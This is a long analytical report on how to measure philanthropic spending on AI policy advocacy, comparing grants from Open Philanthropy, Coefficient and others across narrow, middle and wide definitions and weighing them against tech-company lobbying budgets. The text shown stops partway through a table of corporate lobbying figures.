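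This hypothetical charity could lawfully spend 41% more on lobbying than the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported for 2025, although tax and disclosure law count different contacts as lobbying. Charity status alone therefore can't explain why safety groups report so little lobbying. It is a serious obstacle for a donor who wants one organisation to spend $10 million on lobbying, because this test limits any charity to $1 million.

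### The case for counting research

One of the best arguments for counting research as advocacy comes from a funder, Open Philanthropy, which opened an account of its AI governance grants with a story from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and others wrote a report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of warheads. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar had built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks.

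Open Philanthropy said stories like this inspired its grantmaking. It listed both research and "practice and influence" among the work it wanted to support. A funder that pays for research in the hope of a result like Nunn and Lugar's law is trying to change what governments do, which is how most people would define policy advocacy.

Politico's 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* argued that Open Philanthropy was already shaping AI policy through grants to think tanks that Congress relies on for technical advice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million for research on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity in the spring of 2023. Experts from both institutions then testified to a Senate panel about long-term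 dangers from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

CSET's $97 million equals 29% of the $336 million in Open Philanthropy AI safety grants that the field's funding overview counted up to 2023. That total probably includes the CSET grants, since Open Philanthropy classed the first one as AI governance. A count limited to lobbying would leave out all of the CSET grants.

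Politico's clearest example of a researcher turning to advocacy was Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson replied that the plan was not yet final and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. Open Philanthropy made its AI grant to RAND that same month, so it can hardly have paid for much of the plan. But sorting grants by their stated purpose can miss advocacy, because a think tank's researchers may also promote a specific law.

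CSET gave a similar answer to RAND's, saying it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security, another recipient, said it takes no institutional positions on policy. These replies address whether funders dictate findings, but the critics Politico interviewed worried more about the choice of subject. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. A funder can have that effect without changing any report, by paying for much more work on one danger than on the others.

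### The Horizon fellows

Politico's main subject was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows in government this way. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows.

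Fellows were soon working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation. Another fellow came directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

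Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that only partly fits these statements. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

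The congressional offices described more limited roles than the headline suggests. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, while the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Heinrich's office said that senior staff supervised its fellow. Offices have reason to play down an outsider's influence, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would be involved in drafting legislation. Still, Politico showed that the fellows had access to people writing AI laws, but did not show that they had changed any of those laws.

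Politico also raised a possible financial motive, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and licensing might protect the leading companies from competitors. Levine answered that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the rules would favour the leading companies anyway. The dispute matters for judging the donors, but it doesn't affect how the grants should be counted.

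Fellowships belong in a middle count because they are meant to put people with certain expertise where officials make policy. They would probably not appear as lobbying in any filing, since a fellow who drafts a senator's bill is working for the senator. Horizon's first $3 million was less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023, so including it hardly changes the total. Critics who consider Horizon one of the most effective parts of the network therefore can't use the total to show that.

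### The case against counting research

The first argument for leaving research out is based on what the grants pay for. MATS, Redwood and BlueDot together received about $102 million from Coefficient in 2025, according to a list of grants compiled by the writer who urged donors towards 501(c)(4)s. That was about a quarter of Coefficient's AI safety giving that year, and it funded experiments on models and training for people, many of whom will take jobs in AI companies or laboratories. Calling it policy spending would be misleading even if a few of those people later advise a legislator.

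Another argument is that a researcher may reach a conclusion the funder didn't expect, whereas a lobbyist hired to support a bill can't decide to oppose it. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance offered to fund projects arguing that a current policy proposal would be "unfeasible or unwise". But researchers had much less freedom to choose their questions than their conclusions, because the same document limited the subject to catastrophic risks. Coefficient also told applicants that familiarity with its perspective would probably help their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

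It also asked for policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. Developing such proposals is research, but it is much closer to drafting a law than to research on how a model represents numbers.

A reasonable test is whether the donor would still pay for the work if no government could act on it. Redwood's donors probably would, because AI companies could use its methods without a law. Donors to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy almost certainly wouldn't, since a think tank on AI policy has little purpose without policymakers. Under this test, the total would exclude most technical research but include most think-tank research, even research opposing regulation. The test is less helpful for a group such as Epoch AI, whose data on trends would interest companies, investors and officials.

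### Journalism grants

The test doesn't settle journalism either, because readers can use good reporting whatever their government does. The largest example in AI safety is the Tarbell Center, the nonprofit behind the $10 million pledge for news coverage. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in its grants database, lists $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient gave 89% of it and Tallinn 8%.

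The center's main programme trains people for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The center now also gives money to news organisations. Tani reported that the first grant from its new fund was $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a video podcast from the US public broadcaster NPR. The center gave NPR another $250,000 for a reporting desk that covers politics, money and power. The fund's $10 million should last until the end of 2027, so it is not a yearly figure. Adding the NPR grants to a total that already includes Coefficient's grants to the center would count the same money twice.

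Critics can fairly say that a donor worried about AI catastrophe is paying for coverage of AI, but that doesn't show that the coverage favours the donor's views. Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 grant to the center, wrote that its journalists often asked critical questions about the limits of research and made fewer factual errors than most. His praise is evidence that at least one donor wanted accurate reporting, but he had already decided to support the center.

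An estimate that counts the Tarbell Center should also count similar programmes with different politics. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announced up to $25,000 each for nine journalists investigating AI's present effects. The Pulitzer Center complained that large technology companies were "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". For the first time, it also required each fellow to carry out a plan for getting the findings to the communities and policymakers who need them. This requirement makes the fellowship, as described, more openly aimed at policy than Tarbell's.

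Manifund, which compiles grants, is inconsistent in how it classifies gifts to the same journalism organisation. It labels several small gifts to the Tarbell Center from June 2026 as "Advocacy", but puts Tallinn's $807,000 from September under "Training pipelines". A total of the "Advocacy" entries would therefore include a gift of $50 to Tarbell and leave out the $807,000.

### Three grants out of 158

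Keyword searches produce larger errors of the same kind. The writer who urged donors towards 501(c)(4)s searched Coefficient's 158 listed grants for "policy" and found three, which went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good (for a policy fellowship). Because these made up 1.9% of the grants, the largest funder seemed to have almost no interest in policy.

A commenter identified five more grants, each above $1 million, to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Tarbell Center. None of these names contains the search term, and a funder that gives general support may not describe the work in detail. The writer conceded that the search was "not the most robust methodology", but said that the main aim had been to find grants to 501(c)(4)s and that all five recipients seemed to be charities. The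 additions therefore did not change the finding about 501(c)(4)s.

The list was also incomplete. The web page described its entries as "featured grants", and Manifund later counted 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025. Eight policy grants would be 5.1% of the shorter list and 3.5% of the longer one, but neither percentage is reliable because nobody had checked the other entries for policy work.

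Even a correct count of grants would be a poor measure of money, because grants vary widely in size. Coefficient's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was more than six times that. That grant was not one of the five the commenter named, so the earlier minimum estimate for policy grants rises slightly, to $16.5 million.

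A search for the word "policy" could also pick up purely technical grants, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. The safer method is to go through the recipients one by one, find out what each does, and add up dollars instead of entries. This takes much longer, and people will still disagree about some recipients, but they can at least see which ones.

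### The complaint that funders avoid advocacy

Critics say donors have bought too much influence, but some people inside the safety movement say donors have barely tried to gain any. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. In a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and argued that it should have three advocates for every researcher.

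Green-Lowe used the websites of relevant organisations and some LinkedIn profiles to sort people, mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He did not publish the list of names, partly because some organisations prefer not to be known as AI safety groups, so outsiders can't easily check his classifications.

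The ratio depends on some of his exclusions, though researchers outnumber advocates with or without them. He left out his own ten staff because they were likely to lose their jobs soon, and counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI and 64 researchers at three British groups, and adding them instead would raise it to 5.2.

Green-Lowe's figures also help explain how both complaints can arise. A middle count would include nearly all of his 258 people under AI policy advocacy, because they study or promote policy, but only 22% of them are advocates by his own definition.

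A former colleague of Green-Lowe's made a similar estimate for money. Working from public grant lists and conversations, the colleague was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave the colleague a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million a year if total funding is about $800 million, as the colleague assumed. Manifund's total for 2025 is much lower, at $566 million, and 2.5% of that would be about $14 million. The 2.5% guess is compatible with the rough 15% estimated earlier for policy as a whole, since that figure includes think tanks, fellowships and journalism.

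Green-Lowe argued for more advocates on the grounds that research helps only if someone uses it. In his analogy, one surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but five surveyors can do little for a single carpenter. He thought governance researchers had already produced more good ideas than the advocates could take to Congress, and he listed 11 proposals that nobody had drafted in detail or promoted.

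Green-Lowe's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, became the main example. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money, after most of the field's institutional donors declined to fund it. Green-Lowe blamed this partly on funders that mostly employ academic researchers and so undervalue political work. The first post in his series was partly a fundraising appeal, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

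The same former colleague gave a more mixed account of the closure, saying that the center had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs, and lost two founding members early amid disagreements about its direction. People who knew the funders said that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center and several other advocacy groups, so the closure is weak evidence that funders as a whole avoid such work.

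Funders' main answer is that advocacy for the wrong policy can do harm. Open Philanthropy explained around the end of 2020 that it often didn't know whether achieving a goal, such as tighter regulation, would make catastrophe less likely or more likely. It illustrated the cost of this uncertainty with two imaginary grants of $1 million:

- The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit.
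- The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit.

In this example, research that removed the risk of harm would double the value of the advocacy. That is a good reason to pay for research first, but only if the research can resolve the uncertainty and somebody then does the advocacy. Green-Lowe replied that by 2025 the field knew enough to support modest measures such as outside audits. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient, had already moved partway toward that view in 2023, when he listed policies he tentatively thought would help.

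Another answer is that research and advocacy overlap. An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that "some of the most useful 'advocacy' looks a lot like research", because policymakers and the public can't debate an idea until someone has written it up clearly. The employee added that the funder had supported AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, but that an increasingly hostile environment limited what the funder could say publicly. Green-Lowe's former colleague had found only one publicly listed Coefficient grant to an advocacy group of this kind, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's tax return shows at least one more, $341,660 to IFP Action for "AI policy".

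Coefficient closed its open call for governance proposals in January 2026, and *Request for Proposals* now says that staff will spend more of their time finding and filling important gaps themselves. Coefficient also expected its total giving for AI governance to keep growing in 2026, but did not say how much would go to research and how much to advocacy.

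## How should a grant with several purposes, years or intermediaries be counted?

People who agree on what counts as advocacy can still get different totals from the same list of grants. In September 2025 Coefficient recommended $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that mostly does technical safety research. The money is for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, and pays for more technical researchers, a fellowship programme and a governance team. FAR.AI also uses a separate $12 million from Coefficient to make grants to outside researchers, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Anyone adding up AI policy money for 2025 has to decide how much of the $28.7 million was for policy, how much to count in that year, and whether the grants to outside researchers are already in the total.

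A formula makes these decisions explicit:

yearly total = sum over all grants of (amount × share for AI policy × share falling in the year) − money already counted at another stage

The amount is what the funder has firmly committed, in one currency and after any revisions. The share for AI policy depends on the definition. Think-tank research counts as 0% under a narrow definition and 100% under a middle one, while a wide definition instead uses the share for reducing AI risk. The share falling in the year is 100% if the tally assigns the whole grant to the year of the award, or 50% if it splits a two-year grant equally. The final subtraction removes dollars that would otherwise be counted twice, for instance because of regranting.

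For the 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a middle count with equal yearly halves gives:

$11,510,081 × 100% × 50% = about $5.76 million a year

Any subtraction has to use the same share of a transfer that the sum used. If a tally counted only 40% of a transfer as policy, subtracting the full transfer would remove money that was never in the total.

Even a grant's dollar amount can vary slightly with the exchange rate used, though the other terms can change a result far more. Open Philanthropy converted BlueDot's 2024 grant of £3,867,018 into $4,977,548, at about $1.29 to the pound. It used rates of about $1.23 and $1.31 for two other grants, and the lower rate would have cut BlueDot's figure by 5%.

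### Splitting a grant between purposes

The simplest rule is all-or-nothing coding, which counts the whole grant under its main purpose. FAR.AI's grant is mainly technical, so a middle count would include none of it. Other people can easily repeat the sorting, and the mistakes partly cancel over hundreds of small grants, but not when one grant is worth $28.7 million.

A fixed split divides the grant equally among its stated purposes. Governance gets half of FAR.AI's grant, or $14.3 million, if the fellowship is part of the technical expansion, and a third, or $9.6 million, if the fellowship is a separate purpose. The difference of almost $5 million depends on how someone reads one sentence in a database. The rule also gives the governance team the same share regardless of its size.

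The budget-share method divides a grant in proportion to what the recipient spends on each activity. The grant's description gives no breakdown, but if the governance team took, for illustration, 10% of the new spending, its part of the grant would be $2.9 million over three years. This is usually the best method when a recipient publishes its costs by programme, but the accounts come out late. They also show how the recipient spends its money overall, while a funder may have paid for something new. If a foundation pays for an old research institute's first policy team, 100% of that grant funds policy work, even if the team is 3% of the institute's budget.

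One author combined two of these rules to work out what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid for in 2025. The author looked at the websites of all 89 organisations that the fund had recommended for grants and assigned each to one or two cause areas. The minimum for a cause counts only grants to organisations that work mainly or only on it. The maximum adds the full grant of every organisation that has it as one of two causes.

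| Cause | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | $28.17 million | $29.40 million | $30.62 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.25 million | $2.57 million | $2.88 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.16 million | $0.29 million |
| Everything else | $1.32 million | $2.11 million | $2.89 million |
| Sum | $31.78 million | $34.23 million | $36.69 million |

Only the averages add up to the total the fund gave. The minimums fall short by $2.46 million, the amount that went to organisations with two causes, and the maximums exceed the total by the same amount. The gap between the minimum and maximum for AI is also $2.46 million, so AI must have been one of the two causes for every such organisation. Taking the average has the same effect as splitting each of their grants equally between the two causes.

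The choice of rule changes the AI total by only 4% in either direction, so it matters little for a wide count. That figure doesn't show how much the rule would change a count of policy funding. This breakdown treats an organisation that both runs experiments on models and briefs legislators as purely AI, so nobody had to split its grant. A middle count would require sorting the $29.4 million again, and many more organisations would be mixed.

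The author considered only each organisation's work over the previous two years, because several earlier recipients had since moved into AI. This is sensible but may not go far enough. General support awarded in 2025 mostly pays for later work, so a group still moving towards AI will spend more of the money on AI than its past work suggests.

General support is harder to divide when the recipient is a large institution. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $6 million to RAND, which also studies defence, health and education. If AI policy made up 5% of RAND's work, applying that share to the gift would add $300,000 to the total. But all of the money went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, where the right share could be close to 100%. The choice of budget can therefore change the result by a factor of up to 20. The sensible choice is the budget of the smallest unit known to have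 received the money.

For Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that unit is the centre, not the university. Under all-or-nothing coding, nearly all of its $97 million from Open Philanthropy counts as policy money. But CSET also funds other organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it among the principal supporters of FAR.AI's expansion, which is mostly technical. If a quarter of CSET's spending went to grants like that or to work on technologies other than AI, the policy part of the $97 million would be about $73 million.

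Sometimes the records allow only a fixed split. Open Philanthropy's entry for $1,866,559 in general support to the Center for AI Safety describes work on "research, field-building, and advocacy" but doesn't give an amount for each. Splitting the grant equally would assign $622,000 to advocacy, twice what the center's separate Action Fund reported spending on lobbying in 2025. A third is probably too much for a narrow count, since the Action Fund exists to do the lobbying.

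Finding budget shares for every grant would take far too long. A reasonable compromise is to count each small grant either in full or not at all, and to use budget shares for the few large mixed grants, with a minimum and a maximum wherever the share is a guess.

### Choosing a year

A multi-year grant can be counted in full in the year it was awarded or spread evenly over its term. The first method requires only the award date, but it makes yearly totals jump. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Award-year counting puts all $11 million in 2021, while spreading puts $2.2 million in each of the five years. Award-year counting is better for studying donors' decisions, while spreading is better for estimating what groups could spend in a given year, and so for comparing them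 with anyone who reports yearly spending.

Spreading a grant across calendar years requires its start date as well as its term. If the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's two-year grant began in April 2025, nine of its 24 months fell in that year, and the 2025 share would be $4.3 million rather than the $5.76 million given by an equal split between two years. The effect is much larger for a grant late in the year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) dates Redwood Research's $36,566,000 to November 2025. If it was a one-year grant starting that month, only $6.1 million belongs to 2025.

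A total that spreads grants over the years they cover also has to include each year's share of earlier grants. BlueDot's $4.98 million grant from 2024 covered two years. Its $25.65 million grant from 2025 has no published term, but if it also covers two years and both grants are split equally, BlueDot had $2.5 million for 2024, $15.3 million for 2025 and $12.8 million for 2026. Counting each grant in the year it was awarded gives $4.98 million, $25.65 million and nothing for 2026, even though BlueDot would still be spending the 2025 grant that year. Spreading only the 2025 awards would leave out the $2.5 million that BlueDot had for 2025 from its 2024 grant.

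A long commitment and its first instalment can also look like two grants. If Redwood's $36.6 million is part of its commitment of more than $70 million, counting both would give a total of over $106 million.

### Promises with conditions and grants that came back

Of Coefficient's $160 million award to Resolution, the new alignment research organisation, $108 million is firm and $52 million is conditional. A tally could enter $160 million, $108 million or something in between. With a 50% chance that Resolution meets the conditions, the expected amount is:

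$108 million + 50% × $52 million = $134 million

A record of what donors have given should start with $108 million and add the other $52 million if and when the conditions are met. An expected amount makes sense in a forecast, but in this record it would be a sum that nobody will ever pay, because Resolution will get either the full $52 million or less, depending on the terms. For Coefficient's 2026 grants, starting with $108 million would lower the total identifiable by November from $527 million to $475 million. It would barely affect a middle count, since Resolution does technical work.

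The FTX Future Fund is a harder case because some recipients had to give money back. The field's funding overview put the fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June 2022 and $32 million by August, so more than a third of the total came in the last weeks before the overview's cut-off. The author warned that the $32 million figure could be too high if the fund had not yet paid everything it had promised.

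In the formula, a grant that FTX announced but never paid has an amount of zero. A grant that FTX paid and the recipient returned can be counted in two ways. Suppose a group received $500,000 in September 2022 and returned it in 2023. For a total of what groups were able to keep, the grant should be removed, which gives zero for both years. For a year-by-year account, it should be recorded as plus $500,000 in 2022 and minus $500,000 in 2023. Counting the $500,000 without subtracting its return is wrong for both purposes, and it also counts the same work twice if another donor then funded the project instead.

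### The Future of Life Institute's $665 million

Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute is so large that the way it is counted can determine a whole tally. Its announced value of $665.8 million was only on paper, and the institute sold the tokens for roughly $500 million. Buterin later said he had expected the institute to cash out only $10 million to $25 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), whose headline values the gift at $1 billion.

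For most purposes the cash from the sale is the best of these figures, because the institute can only spend what the tokens sold for. Weiss-Blatt's restated totals, which *Test Information Space* preserves, use $665 million. Using $500 million instead lowers her $1.1 billion total to $1.0 billion and her $1.5 billion total to $1.4 billion. The correction is modest, and $500 million is only a rough figure.

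The year matters more. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, revealed the size of the institute's funds in March 2024 and wrote that it had "recently" landed the money. A reader who took the date from the article would put the gift about three years too late. But even with the correct date, a tally can enter it at several points:

- When the institute received it: all of the money belongs to 2021, and later years get nothing from it.
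- When the institute regrants it: the money enters in small pieces, such as the $7.1 million of grants that the institute made in 2025. At that rate, $500 million would last 70 years.
- When the institute spends it: the grants count, and so do the institute's own staff and campaigns.

Counting only the regrants leaves out the campaigns, which are the institute's clearest policy advocacy. Counting the gift on receipt in 2021 would require guessing what share would go to AI policy, because the donation was "large and unconditional", as the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page puts it, and the institute's leaders had yet to decide how to use it. According to MEXC, the institute turned towards political advocacy after the sale.

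An estimate of yearly policy money should therefore use the institute's spending. A total of all donations to the field to date can reasonably include the $500 million on receipt, but it must then exclude the institute's later grants and campaigns that the gift pays for. Mixing the two methods would count the gift in 2021 and again as the institute spends it over the following decades.

### Money that passes through several hands

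Money can be counted twice when it passes through an intermediary such as the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2023 the fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made $6.67 million of grants, of which about $4.3 million went to AI safety. A tally that listed Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million as AI money and then added the fund's AI grants would reach about $7.4 million, but would count some of the same money twice.

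There are two ways to fix this, and they give different answers. One is to delete Open Philanthropy's payment and keep the fund's AI grants, for a total of $4.3 million. The other is to keep the payment and delete the part of the fund's grants that it financed. Open Philanthropy supplied about 46% of what the fund gave out, so this removes $2.0 million and leaves:

$3.1 million + $4.3 million − $2.0 million = $5.4 million

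The $1.1 million difference is Open Philanthropy money that the fund spent on causes other than AI. This assumes that the fund mixed its donors' money evenly and granted it in the year it arrived. Deleting the payment into the fund, as the funding overview did, is more accurate here because you can see from the fund's own grants what the money was for. For a regranter that publishes hardly any of its grants, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it is better to count what donors paid in and ignore the grants it makes.

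Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. FAR.AI said that it secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, and Coefficient's $28.7 million must be most of that. Adding the announcement to a list of Coefficient's grants would count nearly all of the money twice. CSET's contribution may overlap too, since CSET has received a large amount from Coefficient.

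Two funders can also announce the same pot of money. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer. Both funders have rows in Manifund's table for 2026. If each row included the full $10 million, the money would be counted twice, and most of the excess would be in the middle count because so much of the work is policy research.

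Advisers add a more confusing overlap. If a Longview client pays $2 million to a think tank, the payment may appear on the client's grants page, in the total that Longview says it directed, and in the think tank's accounts. The solution is to assign each payment to whoever made it and use the advisers' totals only to look for missing payments, since a recommendation is not itself a payment.

Late in 2024, an Open Philanthropy employee and a critic argued online about how much of the giving influenced by Open Philanthropy came from Good Ventures. The critic put it at about 95%, leaving out grants that other donors would have made anyway. The employee denied this, particularly for the AI governance team, and the critic allowed that the share there might be much lower. To support the estimate, the critic gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for about $20 million a year that other donors had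 put into a joint fund. This is a fair way to describe influence, but adding such credit to a sum of payments counts the same money twice. A list with $20 million for the donors and $10 million for their adviser would total $30 million when only $20 million was paid.

The argument matters for AI policy because Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. Counting only Good Ventures' grants would miss those projects and make the policy work look further to the left than it was. A tally of recommendations would overstate the funding for them, because some of the other donors said no. The critic thought, but wasn't confident, that the other donors turned down most of what they were offered.

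### Five grants under different rules

Five published grants are enough to compare these rules. The Redwood and BlueDot grants are two of the largest from 2025, and the other three went to groups that work on policy. The term of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant comes from Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The GovAI entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, which combines two grants. Good Ancestors, an Australian group, also received two grants.

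| Recipient | Awarded | Term | Amount | Narrowest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Redwood Research | November 2025 | Not stated | $36,566,000 | Wide |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | Not stated | $25,649,888 | Wide |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | Two years | $11,510,081 | Middle |
| GovAI | February 2025 | Not stated | $2,995,207 | Middle |
| Good Ancestors | Probably early 2025 | Two years | $580,236 | Narrow |

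The Good Ancestors entry has no date, but it appears on Open Philanthropy's list among grants from around February 2025. The same list has a separate $441,613 grant for GovAI's field-building. Adding it would raise the middle count by 3%.

A wide count includes all five grants and comes to $77.3 million. A middle count includes only the last three and comes to $15.1 million. The narrow count is at most $580,236, or about $290,000 a year. It could be lower because the grants to Good Ancestors support advocacy on catastrophic risks, some of which may not involve AI, and some of the money may pay for research or rent.

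Changing the rules gives these results:

| Rule | Wide | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole grant in the award year | $77.3 million | $15.1 million | $0.58 million |
| One year's share, with one year for each missing term | $71.3 million | $9.0 million | $0.29 million |
| One year's share, with two years for each missing term | $38.7 million | $7.5 million | $0.29 million |
| Award year, with a quarter of BlueDot's grant as policy | $77.3 million | $21.5 million | $0.58 million |
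| Award year, with 15% of every grant as policy and 2.5% as direct advocacy | $77.3 million | $11.6 million | $1.9 million |

The missing grant terms for Redwood and BlueDot change the wide count by over $30 million but don't affect the middle count. GovAI's missing term changes the middle count by only $1.5 million. Getting Redwood's grant dates would therefore do little to improve an estimate of the policy total.

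How BlueDot's purpose is classified matters more. All-or-nothing coding excludes its training from the middle count, although some of the people it trains go into policy. Each 10% of the grant reclassified as policy would add $2.6 million to that count, almost as much as the GovAI entry. Reclassifying a quarter of the grant would raise the count by 43%.

The last row uses the rough field-wide shares from earlier sections. Compared with sorting the grants one by one, this gives a lower middle count and a narrow count more than three times as high. Field-wide shares are reasonable for hundreds of grants that nobody has time to examine, but they are a poor guide to five known grants.

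Budget shares could also raise the narrow count. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant is for general support, and a charity with that yearly budget could legally spend up to $437,500 on lobbying. If the institute spent that much, the narrow count would rise from $290,000 to about $730,000 a year. The higher figure is based on the legal limit, not on the institute's actual lobbying.

Nothing needs to be subtracted within the ledger, because none of the five recipients funds another. Double counting would appear in a tally that ran through 2026, when BlueDot expected to make $11 million of grants. If all of that came out of Coefficient's $25.6 million, adding BlueDot's grants would raise the wide count to $88.3 million without any new money. Each year's list would look correct on its own, because BlueDot received the money in 2025 and would grant it out in 2026.

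The definition still matters far more than the treatment of years or intermediaries. The wide count is about five times the middle count and at least 133 times the narrow one, while spreading the grants over several years at most halves a total. These ratios apply only to the five grants, which are a deliberate mixture rather than a sample. Replacing Redwood's grant with another think tank's, for example, would greatly change the ratio of the wide count to the middle one.

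## How do the totals compare with corporate lobbying budgets?

The choice of what to count matters even more when people compare philanthropic money with company money. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on federal lobbying, while 11 technology companies spent about $105 million, roughly 340 times as much. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year totaled about $400 million, nearly four times the companies' lobbying total. Both ratios are correct, but they give opposite impressions of whether the safety movement has more money than the companies it wants to regulate.

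### What a lobbying report shows

The lobbying figures come from quarterly federal reports known as LD-2s. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, is one example. It reports that three lobbyists, one of them a former aide to two senators, lobbied both houses of Congress on seven bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Like every LD-2, it gives one total cost for the quarter and doesn't break it down by bill.

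The single total works for this group because everything on its list concerns AI, but it is a serious problem for the largest companies. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy, online safety and copyright. Meta could move half its lobbyists from child safety to AI without changing its reported total.

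Two totals may also cover different activities, because an organisation that lobbies for itself can choose among three accounting methods. One uses the disclosure law's definition of lobbying. The other two use definitions from tax law, which can include appeals to the public and the lobbying of state legislatures.

Outsiders can't easily check the amounts lobbyists report. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, lobbyists don't have to keep supporting documents, although official guidance recommends keeping them for six years. ProPublica puts the reporting threshold at $3,000 a quarter, so very small jobs may have no published amount.

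### What the companies reported

Full-year figures for 2025 come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which relies on Bloomberg's numbers. The figures below for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

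| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | almost 6 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | — | — |
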